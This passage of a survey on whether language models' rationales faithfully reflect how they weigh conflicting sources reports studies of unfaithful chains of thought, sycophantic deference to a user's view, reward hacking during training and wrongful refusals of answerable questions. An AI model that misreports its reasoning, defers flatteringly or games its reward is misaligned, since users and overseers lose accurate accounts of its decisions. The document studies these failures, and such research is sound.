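The models had good reason to reject these forecasts. The tool had access only to the observations in the prompt, so it added no independent evidence, and its prediction implied a sudden jump that nothing in the series supported. The models may have relied on the forecasts anyway because the tool gave a value for the exact minute in question, while they would have had to extrapolate from the observations.

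Reordering or relettering the answer options changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points when its sources conflicted, compared with 1 point when it had a single source. The 14-billion-parameter version's accuracy changed by 5 to 6 points in conflicts.

These models answered with a single letter, so the experiment has no rationales to check. But it suggests a simple test for the bridge system. The engineer can move log B to the end of the prompt and ask again. If the answer changes, the system's rationale that "sensors of this type tend to drift" was incomplete.

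### Who said it, and how often

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the effect of a source's name. They showed 13 open models two tables with different values for one attribute of a fictional person, building or organization, so that parametric knowledge could not settle the matter. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The experimenters recorded the probability of each answer with no source named, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change:

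$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

A positive source preference (SP) means the attributions moved the model towards answer A. Overall, government agencies ranked above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. In 11 of the 13 models, both kinds of institution ranked above both kinds of individual. In all 13, newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers tended to rank higher.

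Repeating a table reversed this order, and had much more influence than attributing it to a second account. When the social media table appeared twice, under two different accounts, every model favored it over the government's table, and SP shifted by 33.90 points on average. Showing it twice under the same account shifted SP by 30.04 points. When the table appeared once, with both accounts named in its heading, SP shifted by only 6.17 points and the models still favored the government's table.

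The claim that "two news stories confirm" the inspector's report treats copies as evidence. It also implies that the system counted witnesses, when it may only have responded to seeing the same conclusion three times. To test this, an engineer could replace the two stories with a single line stating that both newspapers reported the inspector's conclusion. If the answer changes, repetition probably influenced it. The effect might be weaker than in the experiment, which repeated tables word for word, because journalists paraphrase.

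Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with further training, which they tried on only one small model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained it to give the same answer probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't, and also prompted it to consider the sources. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed table, the training and prompt together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 points.

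They also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the sources the models had followed. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the replies showed a stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 they showed a significant preference in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B had favored younger people's information over older people's, yet rated the older people as more credible. A model's statement about which source is more credible is therefore unreliable evidence of which source it followed.

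*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found a similar gap between stated judgment and behavior in models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its documents imitate sources ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction. Every model could identify the better sources. But when the only relevant document was untrustworthy, and models were told to ignore such documents and abstain if unsure, every model gave the document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. Models did much better when a reliable document offered a competing answer. The gap was also smaller in models that reason before answering.

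### Claims of expertise and stated reliability

A prompt can also describe a source's reliability directly. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, first alone and then with a sentence attributing a wrong option to someone. When the sentence attributed it to "a subject expert", models that had first answered correctly switched to that option 41.1% of the time, though the prompts gave no evidence that the expert existed. The rate was 12.5% when the sentence attributed the option to most people who had seen the question.

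In another version, the sentence described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often each model switched.

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Deferring to a source that is right 90% of the time can be sensible, since the models could not know that this particular claim was false. But a rationale that cites the source's accuracy is faithful only if that number affected the answer. It clearly did for Gemma, while Qwen switched about a quarter of the time whatever the number was. If Qwen had explained a switch by writing "this source is right 90% of the time", that explanation would have been plausible and supported by the prompt, but Qwen would have been about as likely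 to switch if the figure had been 20%.

Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often models switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence, so the small percentages may be noise. The experimenters also turned off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could.

### Impossible statistics in a four-source thread

Most of these experiments recorded answers without reasons. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) collected both answers and reasons in more than a million trials, using Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 Think and GPT-5.4.

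Each trial is a workplace chat in which four sources give estimates and someone asks an AI assistant for its own estimate. In one scenario, colleagues discuss what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner guesses 85%, a bank reports 82%, one of the company's customers says 80%, and an analyst calculates 49%. The other scenarios are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

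The experimenters varied how the analyst's message presented its estimate. It could make a bare claim or describe a sound method (18 months of data on 2,400 accounts) with no statistics, valid statistics, or statistics that the data could not have produced. Two further versions replaced the method with technical jargon that didn't suit the task.

For the retention estimate, the impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the margin on either side should be about

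$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{2400}} \approx 0.02$$

or two percentage points, which gives an interval from roughly 47% to 51%. The reported interval is therefore some 67 times too narrow. The advertising message reported a p-value smaller than a test on 14 regions can yield. The disease message reported a correlation of 0.97, although measurement error in such data caps it at about 0.75.

To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley use the Source Preference Index (SPI):

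$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{consensus}}{\text{focal value} - \text{consensus}}$$

The focal value is the analyst's figure, and the consensus is the average of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means that the model followed the consensus, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure. In one trial the consensus was about 82 and the analyst said 49. Sonnet's reasoning settled on 52 to 55, with a midpoint of 53.5:

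$$\text{SPI} = \frac{53.5 - 82}{49 - 82} = \frac{-28.5}{-33} \approx 0.86$$

This is equivalent to giving the analyst 86% of the weight and the other three sources a combined 14%. Equal weights would have produced an SPI of 0.25 and an estimate of about 74.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a sound method with valid statistics raised the SPI by an average of 0.445 over a bare claim. Impossible statistics worked almost as well. Opus had an average SPI of 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, while GPT-5.4 had the largest difference of any model, at 0.58 and 0.48. The unsuitable jargon had little effect. A reader might expect a rationale to discuss a conflict of interest, but disclosing one changed the SPI by only 0.018 on average.

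#### Noticing the flaw

The models could often find these flaws when they saw only the analyst's message and were told to review its statistics. All six also criticized every valid message, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. The rate was 95% to 100% for the narrow interval. For the correlation, it was 20% for GPT-5.4 and 75% to 97% for the other models. No model identified the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time.

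In the chat, the models rarely questioned the same statistics in their reasoning traces (their chains of thought). They questioned the narrow interval in 12.4% to 29.4% of trials, depending on the model, and the other two flaws in at most 6.3%. Even after questioning the interval, Opus endorsed the analyst 65% of the time, Sonnet 48% and Haiku 77%. After questioning the other two flaws, the three Claude models endorsed the analyst at least 84% of the time. GPT-5.4 is missing from this analysis because its interface doesn't show its reasoning.

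A language model classified the traces, and one of the experimenters labelled 100 of them as a check. For 81 of those, the two agreed on whether the trace contained doubt about the statistic. The classifier missed 11 traces that the experimenter had flagged and included 8 that the experimenter had not, so the percentages are approximate.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can check statistics but don't do so when combining sources. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the reviewer was told to look for problems and the assistant was told to produce an estimate. The models also had little ability to check the p-value in the first place.

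They also argue that models treat impossible precision as a sign of credibility, but their results differ by scenario. They calculated the analyst's share of the total influence on the estimate, which would be 25% if all four sources counted equally. In the retention scenario, the analyst's share for Sonnet was 44% with no statistics, 66% with valid ones and 44% with the impossible interval. Opus and GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern, so in all three models the analyst had essentially the same influence with the impossible interval as with no statistics.

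The disease scenario supports the argument much better. Opus gave the analyst a 75% share when the message reported a correlation of 0.71, and an 84% share when it reported an impossible 0.97, even though Opus had identified that flaw in 96% of its isolated reviews.

#### Prompts that ask for checking

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the prompt. A general request to evaluate the sources critically made no useful difference. Asking models to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics in some models, but also that of valid ones. The third addition was a checklist that named the kinds of flaw used in the experiment and told the model to give less weight to any source that failed it. They intended this as a best case, since nobody would normally know the flaws in advance.

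The table shows the average SPI with and without the checklist, calculated from the changes they report.

| Model | Valid, ordinary prompt | Impossible, ordinary prompt | Valid, checklist | Impossible, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
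| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Pradhan and Goley's term for the outcome, "blanket skepticism", is too strong. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, and for GPT-5.4 the valid statistics lost only 0.04 while the impossible ones lost 0.22. They use the term because every model that lowered its trust in impossible statistics also lowered its trust in valid ones, which is a fair objection to using the checklist as a remedy. For Qwen and OLMo, the checklist even increased the influence of impossible statistics.

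#### Signals inside the model

All four models that allow extended reasoning to be turned off showed the same pattern without it, so the written reasoning neither caused nor corrected the problem. Pradhan and Goley therefore examined the internal activity of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 with probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect a property from that activity. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

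Probes for distinguishing a sound method from unsuitable jargon scored 0.83 on Qwen and 0.92 on OLMo. Probes for distinguishing valid from impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read only the analyst's message, the scores for statistics were 0.87 and 0.88. However, that calculation gives full credit to probes that consistently give the wrong answer, and some did.

Pradhan and Goley infer that combining sources suppresses the models' signal for valid numbers. A safer conclusion is that the chat contains no such signal that transfers between scenarios. Within the retention scenario, a probe on OLMo separated impossible from valid intervals almost perfectly, at 0.995. The probe may have detected the unusual digits rather than their impossibility, but the information was available to the model in some form.

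### Leaving out the cause and ignoring a known flaw

Suppose a model sides with a social media account because the account's table appeared twice, but writes in its trace that the account seemed well informed. The trace is unfaithful because it omits the repetition that decided the answer. Only a test such as deleting the duplicate would reveal that influence.

Sonnet's trace in the retention trial has a different fault. Sonnet writes that the analyst's interval is suspicious and that "something seems off", but still concludes that the analyst should get significant weight. Its estimate of 52 to 55 matches that conclusion, so from the outside the trace appears to be a fairly accurate account of bad reasoning. A claim to have discounted the analyst heavily would have been less accurate, because the impossible statistics lowered Sonnet's average SPI only from 0.72 to 0.64.

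The bridge system could fail in either way. It might reopen the bridge because the inspector's report came last in the prompt, but give sensor drift as the reason. Or it might call strain above the limit a serious warning, then declare the bridge safe without addressing that warning. An engineer can catch the unaddressed warning by reading the rationale, but would need to rerun the system with the sources reordered to find out that their order had affected the answer.

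A model can also mention a flaw in its trace but omit it from the explanation that a user sees. In one disease trial, Opus noted that the correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting, but later cited the same figure as a strength of the analyst's model. If a product displayed only the later passage, the user would not learn of the doubt.

### Whether the answer admits a conflict

A model that cannot settle a conflict could at least report it. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with "Can't be answered" as a third option. This was a reasonable answer because the tables were unattributed and gave no basis for choosing. Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 3%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50% (59.4%).

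Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) propose *ConflictScore*, a measure of unacknowledged conflict between sources in longer answers. Many automatic measures of support pool the documents and pass any claim that at least one of them supports. ConflictScore splits the answer into claims and has a language model label each claim against each document as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. One version of the score is the proportion of claims that some documents support and others contradict. An answer with four such claims out of six scores 0.67, and lower scores are better.

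A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, which rewards answers that mention both sides. "The bridge is safe to reopen" counts as a conflict because documents A, C and D support it and document B contradicts it. "The inspector found no damage, but the sensors recorded excess strain" doesn't count as a conflict because all four documents support part of it.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B on 100 questions for which web pages gave opposing answers. About half of the claims in the models' answers agreed with one supplied document but contradicted at least one other (scores of 0.51, 0.53 and 0.54, respectively). Prompts that asked for balance barely helped. The lowest score with these prompts was 0.50, for GPT-5.4-Mini, and the more emphatic of the two prompts raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0.54 to 0.56.

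Another version of the score measures how one-sided each disagreement is by dividing the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict the claim. For "the bridge is safe to reopen" this gives 1/4. Without the two news stories, which repeat the inspector's conclusion, it would be 1/2. Such copies make the same unqualified answer look better, so anyone using this version should merge dependent sources first.

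## Getting a language model to write the rationale

A system can write its rationale before the answer, together with it, or afterwards. If it writes the rationale afterwards, it may cite sources it had when it answered or sources it found later. Text can influence only what the model writes after it, so the order limits what the system can truthfully claim in a rationale about how it reached its answer.

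### What each order permits

Suppose the bridge system answers "safe to reopen" from parametric knowledge, then searches for documents that support this answer and cites A, C and D. This is post-rationalization. The system could truthfully report at most that these sources agree with its answer, and a search for support may well miss B. The search results can affect the final answer only if the system then revises its draft.

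When the system explains an answer from sources it already had, those sources may have produced the answer, so the rationale can be faithful. But the prompt now includes the finished answer, and the model can argue for it however it arose. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models, which answered multiple-choice questions and then wrote five explanations of each answer. The study ranked the words of each question by their influence on the answer and by their influence on each explanation, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. On one set of commonsense questions, the larger model's correlation averaged 0.32 for the best explanation of each answer and 0.05 for the worst. All five explained the same answer, so the difference arose while the model was writing the explanations.

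Many systems produce the answer and its rationale together by adding a citation at the end of each sentence. The model writes the claim before the citation, so the citation can influence later sentences but not the sentence it is attached to.

Attribute-first generation reverses this. The system selects passages from the sources, arranges them into a plan, and then writes each sentence from the passages assigned to it. If the writing step receives nothing else, a sentence about the inspection cannot draw on the strain log, and the citation records the passages the model was given. The sentence can still include knowledge the model learned in training. The selection also needs explaining. A system that chose passages from A because A came last in the prompt would cite A accurately without explaining why it passed over B.

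Only when the model writes its reasons first can the whole rationale influence the answer. It doesn't have to, though.

### Why writing first does not guarantee use

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined search agents, models that alternate between writing thoughts, sending search queries and reading the results before they answer. One version of the agent Search-R1 gave exactly the right answer to 48.8% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, but its last thought contained the answer in only 3.2% of cases.

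A search for matching text can miss a paraphrase, but Zhou and colleagues also read some of the transcripts. The agent often went straight from the retrieved passages to another query without reasoning about what it had found. It kept searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. The answers must have come from the passages or from memory, but the agent's written thoughts don't show how it reached them.

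The main version of Search-R1 did better, with its last thought containing the answer 80.8% of the time. But a language model judged that its thoughts properly used the retrieved passages in only 68.5% of cases, and in 56.4% of cases on questions that require combining several facts.

Mishra and colleagues saw a similar problem with Chain-of-Note, a prompting method in which a model writes a note on each document before answering. They gave three models 128 questions whose documents did not contain enough evidence for an answer. The models wrote their notes and then answered every question.

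### A structured trace

Mishra and colleagues had more success with training. Their models learn to write a trace in a fixed format before responding. For each document, the model writes a verdict ("supports", "partially supports" or "irrelevant"), a one-sentence key fact and a rough quality label based on the document's web address. It then assigns the documents as a group to one of Cattan and colleagues' five conflict types. Finally, it responds with either an answer with citations or a fixed refusal sentence.

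The format has no field for where a source got its information, so in the bridge case nothing in it would lead the model to merge C and D with A.

The training set has 943 examples, including 81 that Mishra and colleagues used to choose between versions of each model. A separate benchmark has 736 questions, of which 608 can be answered from the documents and 128 should be refused. A panel of language models supplied the labels by weighted vote, and its verdicts matched those of most human reviewers on 92 of 100 sampled documents. The training therefore teaches a model to write traces that the panel would label correct, but those traces don't describe how the model reached its answers.

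Mishra and colleagues report four scores:

- Refusal F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's refusals that were warranted, with recall R, the share of the 128 unanswerable questions that it refused: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.
- Behaviour Adherence is the share of responses that treat the conflict as its type requires.
- Factual Grounding measures how many claims a suitable document supports, provided that the response also cites that document.
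- Single-Truth Recall measures how often the response adopts the correct answer as its own conclusion, on the 487 questions that have one.

The table gives the range across four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The long prompt explains the whole procedure in 1,965 words, while the short one has 40 words and doesn't mention the trace.

| Score | Long prompt, untrained | Long prompt, trained | Short prompt, untrained | Short prompt, trained |
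|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal F1 | 0.255–0.429 | 0.826–0.926 | 0.000–0.031 | 0.839–0.934 |
| Behaviour Adherence | 0.660–0.811 | 0.780–0.821 | 0.727–0.747 | 0.768–0.809 |
| Factual Grounding | 0.617–0.851 | 0.796–0.852 | 0.031–0.108 | 0.792–0.857 |
| Single-Truth Recall | 0.561–0.733 | 0.644–0.749 | 0.700–0.773 | 0.627–0.738 |

The improvement in refusals is large and consistent: across all the prompts, including one of intermediate length, untrained models scored at most 0.429 and trained models at least 0.826. The jump in Factual Grounding under the short prompt is less impressive than it looks, because that prompt doesn't specify a citation format and a claim without a citation gets no credit, however well the documents support it. With the long prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than the trained version (0.851 and 0.812).

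The trained models also did not become consistently better at finding the right answer. Single-Truth Recall rose in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The Behaviour Adherence figures depend on automatic judges that agreed with human reviewers only 74.5% of the time.

To find out what the trace contributes, Mishra and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same examples without the trace. Under the short prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.015 on Refusal F1 before training, 0.796 after training on answers alone, and 0.934 after training with traces. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on examples of good answers and refusals. The trace-trained version wrongly refused 17 of the 608 answerable questions, compared with 52 for the answer-only version. This difference may not be entirely due to the trace, because the trace-trained version had 48 additional examples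 and was also trained on separate tasks, such as predicting only the conflict type. The trace-trained version's outputs were about ten times as long as the answer-only version's.

#### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Mishra and colleagues tested the parts of the trace by adding correct annotations to the prompt (an oracle ablation). With correct notes on each document, the trained models improved on every measure of grounding and citation. With the correct conflict type, Behaviour Adherence rose by an average of 0.013 and improved in 8 of 9 configurations. The effect of supplying both was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. Mishra and colleagues take this as support for treating the stages as separable.

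These results show that the trained models can use correct notes when someone supplies them in the prompt. They don't show that the answer depends on the model's own trace, because the model can draw on the notes directly when it writes the answer, whatever it puts in the trace.

Neither kind of annotation changed the average accuracy of the decision to answer or refuse by more than 0.004, although training had helped most there. Accuracy was already between 0.927 and 0.976, so there was little room for improvement. But the models' own verdicts on documents matched the panel's only 74% to 87% of the time, so the correct notes must have contradicted many of those verdicts while leaving most decisions unchanged. The decision may not depend much on the written verdicts, or it may just be that one wrong verdict among several documents seldom matters.

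A direct test would be to edit the trace, as *Breaking the Chain* did with intermediate structures. For example, an engineer could change the verdict on log B to "irrelevant" and see whether the answer changes.

### Planning around a reader's questions

A prompt can also shape the rationale without any training. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Sovrano and Bacchelli, 2026) starts from the observation that a good explanation answers questions the reader didn't ask. An ordinary retrieval system searches only for what the user asked, so the model fills in the background from memory.

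Their method, chain-of-illocution prompting, also searches for the background. The name refers to the philosopher Achinstein's account of explaining as an illocutionary act, something a person does by speaking. Here, the act is answering explicit and implicit questions. The system first builds a bank of questions from the source text. For each question a user asks, it selects a few from the bank, retrieves passages for them, and writes the explanation from what it finds. If a student asks "What is dependency injection?", the system might also search for "What is a dependency?" and "Why inject a dependency instead of instantiating it directly?"

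Sovrano and Bacchelli tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 90 popular programming questions and three textbooks. They measured source adherence, the share of clauses in an explanation that closely match a clause in the textbook. Without retrieval, the median was 0%. With ordinary retrieval, it was 22% to 40%, depending on the model, even though the prompt required a page reference for every statement. Planning around the reader's questions raised adherence by up to 63%, but adherence remained moderate, and some of the gains for GPT-4o and Mixtral were not statistically significant. In a study with 165 participants, this planning did not significantly reduce satisfaction with the explanations.

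Sovrano and Bacchelli describe this as faithfulness to the source, which is closer to support as defined here. But the models almost never matched the textbook without retrieval, so the matches they produced with it probably came from the retrieved passages. However, the measure compares numerical representations of meaning, and two clauses can score as similar even if one negates the other. Correct background can also score low if the textbook doesn't cover it.

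A reader of the answer about the bridge would want to know when someone last calibrated the sensors and whether the journalists had their own evidence. If the system searches for this before answering, it can replace the remark about drift with what it finds, or change its answer. In Chain-of-Verification, which Sovrano and Bacchelli consider complementary, the model drafts an answer first, then writes questions to check the draft, answers them and revises. The model could then truthfully report in its rationale which check changed the answer.

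### Training without correct rationales to copy

Mishra and colleagues could train on correct traces because people or other models can judge whether a document supports an answer. Nobody can prepare correct examples of faithful explanations in the same way. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* explains that an explanation's faithfulness depends on how the particular model's decisions change when its input changes, so examples computed for one model or stage of training may be wrong for the next.

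Fully faithful explanations are unavailable, so *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) approximates them. It identifies a word that strongly influenced a model's decision and builds a "pseudo-faithful" explanation around it. Other methods reward something a program can measure, and their success depends on how closely that measure tracks faithfulness.

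#### Consistency between search, evidence and answer

Reinforcement learning often rewards a search agent only for correct answers, which gives it no direct reason to write thoughts that match its evidence. Zhou and colleagues add two smaller rewards in a method they call VERITAS:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

R_correct rewards an answer that exactly matches the reference. R_evidence rewards thoughts that make proper use of the passages just retrieved, as judged by a smaller language model trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts. R_answer rewards a last thought that contains the answer. Zhou and colleagues left out a reward for queries that follow from the preceding thought, because the agents they built on already wrote such queries.

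Averaged over seven sets of questions, the evidence score rose from 0.608 to 0.693 and the answer score from 0.808 to 0.870. Accuracy rose slightly, from 43.1% to 44.5%. The gains were uneven, and on one set of trivia questions the answer score fell from 0.898 to 0.838. The evidence score comes from the same judge model that supplied the reward, so part of its rise may reflect that model's quirks. However, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples.

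The timing of the extra rewards also mattered. Zhou and colleagues introduced them only after a first round of training for correctness alone. In a version that rewarded only correctness and use of evidence, using both rewards from the start produced a much higher evidence score than adding the evidence reward later (0.766 instead of 0.697), but lower accuracy (43.3% instead of 44.7%). They call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The figures don't establish that, since 43.3% is about what the original agent achieved, and a trade-off between evidence use and accuracy would look the same.

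The more basic limit is that these rewards depend on whether the thought agrees with the passages and the answer, not on how the agent chose the answer. An agent could choose its answer from memory, write a thought that summarizes the passages correctly and includes the answer, and collect the full reward.

#### Matching the influences on answer and explanation

Admoni and colleagues reward explanations that draw on the same parts of the input as the answer did. Their score is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the words in the input:

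$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here m is the number of words, and d_i is the difference between word i's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. Ranking the four bridge sources in place of words shows how this works. Suppose A influenced the answer most, followed by C, D and B, while the explanation, with its remark about drift, draws most on B, followed by A, C and D. The ranks differ by 1 for A, C and D and by 3 for B, so

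$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6(1+1+1+9)}{4(16-1)} = -0.2$$

For each question, Admoni and colleagues take the explanations with the highest and lowest scores out of five. They then train the model with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected text. This improved the scores without reducing accuracy on the questions, including in other subject areas. Ordinary training on the same data, in which the model imitates examples, did not produce comparable gains.

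The improvement did not carry over from one method of measuring influence to the other. Admoni and colleagues used LIME, which blanks out words in many combinations and records how the probability of the output changes, and Layer Integrated Gradients, which calculates influence from how sensitive the output is to changes inside the model. The two methods gave quite different results even before training. On the commonsense questions, the larger model's average correlation was 0.18 under LIME and 0.42 under the gradient method. The model may therefore have learned to score well on the particular measure used in training, and it is hard to say which measure, if either, comes closer to faithfulness.

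The score also measures only which words influenced the writing of the explanation, not what the explanation states. A model could draw heavily on log B to write a rationale that falsely says the log made no difference to the answer.

#### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a language model for chains of thought that let an observer predict its outputs, a property called simulatability. The observer is a second language model, called the simulator.

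1. Add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion of what the answer should be.
2. Run the model with and without the cue.
3. Show the simulator the chain of thought and answer from the run with the cue, and ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its chain of thought to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts.
5. Train the model to produce the chains of thought that led to correct predictions and avoid the ones that did not.

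The reward applies in both directions. A chain of thought should report the cue when it changed the answer and should not blame it otherwise. To measure this, Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identifies as unaffected. A simulator that never detected a cue would have perfect specificity but a G-mean of zero.

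The training raised the G-mean of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On the set that tests whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. With another large model, Qwen3-235B, the method scored 25 points higher than the best of several prompts asking for faithful reasoning. The models' accuracy on the questions usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points.

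In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the chain of thought noted her opinion but gave other grounds for answering no. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was wrong, then continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and again answered no. The model was as deferential as before, but a reader could now see it. Training may have changed how the model reaches its answer as well as how it describes doing so, because it now writes out a case for "yes" before deferring to her.

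The method works less well outside such cues. When Hase and Potts tried more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, the gain came from more predictable answers and not from better chains of thought. Training on either cues or general changes didn't improve results on the other.

Cues *against* an answer were also difficult. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favored an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that discouraged one, such as a fake code comment labeling an option incorrect. In the bridge case, log B is the source that counts against reopening. A strain log differs greatly from a planted comment, but an engineer shouldn't assume that training on persuasive cues would make the system report the log's influence accurately.

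#### Changing the behavior instead

Changing a model's behavior can also fix a mismatch between that behavior and the rationale. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that changes either the explanations or the behavior. Explanation training changes a model's explanations so that they better predict its existing behavior. In one experiment, the refusal rules in models' explanations became more accurate. Behavior training changes what the model does so that it follows its stated principles. If the bridge system counts sources but its rationale describes weighing their reliability, explanation training would aim to make the rationale describe the counting, and behavior training would aim to make the system weigh reliability.

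## Systems in which the stated reasons determine the answer

Training can bring a rationale closer to a model's behavior, but the two may still differ on the next question. A designer can rule out some mismatches by making the system compute its answer from the rationale, which researchers call faithfulness by construction. If the bridge system calculates its answer with a formula, and the rationale lists every number the formula uses, then no experiment is needed to show that those numbers produced the answer.

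The guarantee that the stated reasons determine the answer covers only the last step. A neural network still picks the passages, writes the program or sets the numbers, and its choices may depend on factors that don't appear in the rationale.

### Answering only from extracted passages

The oldest of these designs, select-then-predict, comes from text classification. A selector marks some of the words in a document, and a predictor labels the document using only those words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits the idea to a 2016 paper by Lei and colleagues, who trained the two parts together, the predictor to find the right label from the selected words and the selector to pick words that helped it do so.

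The weakness is that the selector processes the whole document, so it can determine an answer itself and then pick words that lead the predictor to it. In the bridge case, it might reach "safe" from all four texts and pass on only the phrase "fit for traffic". The predictor would rely on that phrase, but the selector would already have determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this objection in 2021, according to *This Reads Like That* (2023). They suggested classifying from the full text and then building up an extract until it leads to the same label on its own. That shows the extract is sufficient for the answer, but not that the classifier relied on it.

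*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) identifies two other problems with joint training. First, nothing stops the selector from leaving out useful information. The paper adds an adversarial component that discourages such omissions, which might keep log B in the extract. Second, the selector has no direct access to the outcome it is meant to justify. The paper therefore has the selector predict the outcome and use that prediction when it selects. This may produce better extracts, but it also makes post-rationalization possible, because the selector predicts the outcome before it chooses the reasons.

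Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, train the parts separately in a system called FRESH.

1. A first model reads the full texts and learns to predict the labels. Its only use is to give each word an importance score.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the unbroken passage with the highest total.
3. A new classifier learns and answers from the extracts alone.

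The extracts ranged from 10% of the text for medical abstracts to 30% for film reviews. Jain and colleagues report that their system made better predictions than jointly trained systems, and they note that shorter extracts will probably reduce accuracy.

They also point out that the importance scores don't have to be faithful, because the extract is faithful "with respect to" the final classifier no matter how it was chosen. This is true, but it means only that no text outside the extract influenced the classifier. It doesn't show which words inside the extract mattered, or how. The extractor also learns from a model that has read the full input and reached its own answer, so it may favor passages that suit that answer. If it drops log B, the engineer sees a faithful extract with no sign of a conflict.

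### Programs that a solver runs

A second design has a language model translate the problem into a formal language and leaves the reasoning to a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a model writes the formal version, a solver derives the answer, and a model or a set of rules puts the answer back into ordinary language. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) gives an example with invented words. "Stella is a dumpus" becomes a fact, "every dumpus is not red" becomes a rule, and the solver checks whether Stella is not red.

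For the bridge, the facts might be that the inspector found no damage and that the strain exceeds the limit. Suppose the model also writes two rules, that a bridge without damage is safe and that a bridge strained above the limit is not. These facts and rules contradict each other, so the solver cannot determine whether the bridge is safe. The model has to add a rule about which source takes precedence, such as "ignore sensors that have gone five years without calibration", and that rule determines the answer. An engineer can read the rule and check the calibration date, but the program does not include the model's reason for choosing that rule over another.

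*Logic-LM* describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the translation is correct. Strictly, a program that mistranslated log B would still be faithful but would not be supported by the sources, and the engineer could find the wrong line in it.

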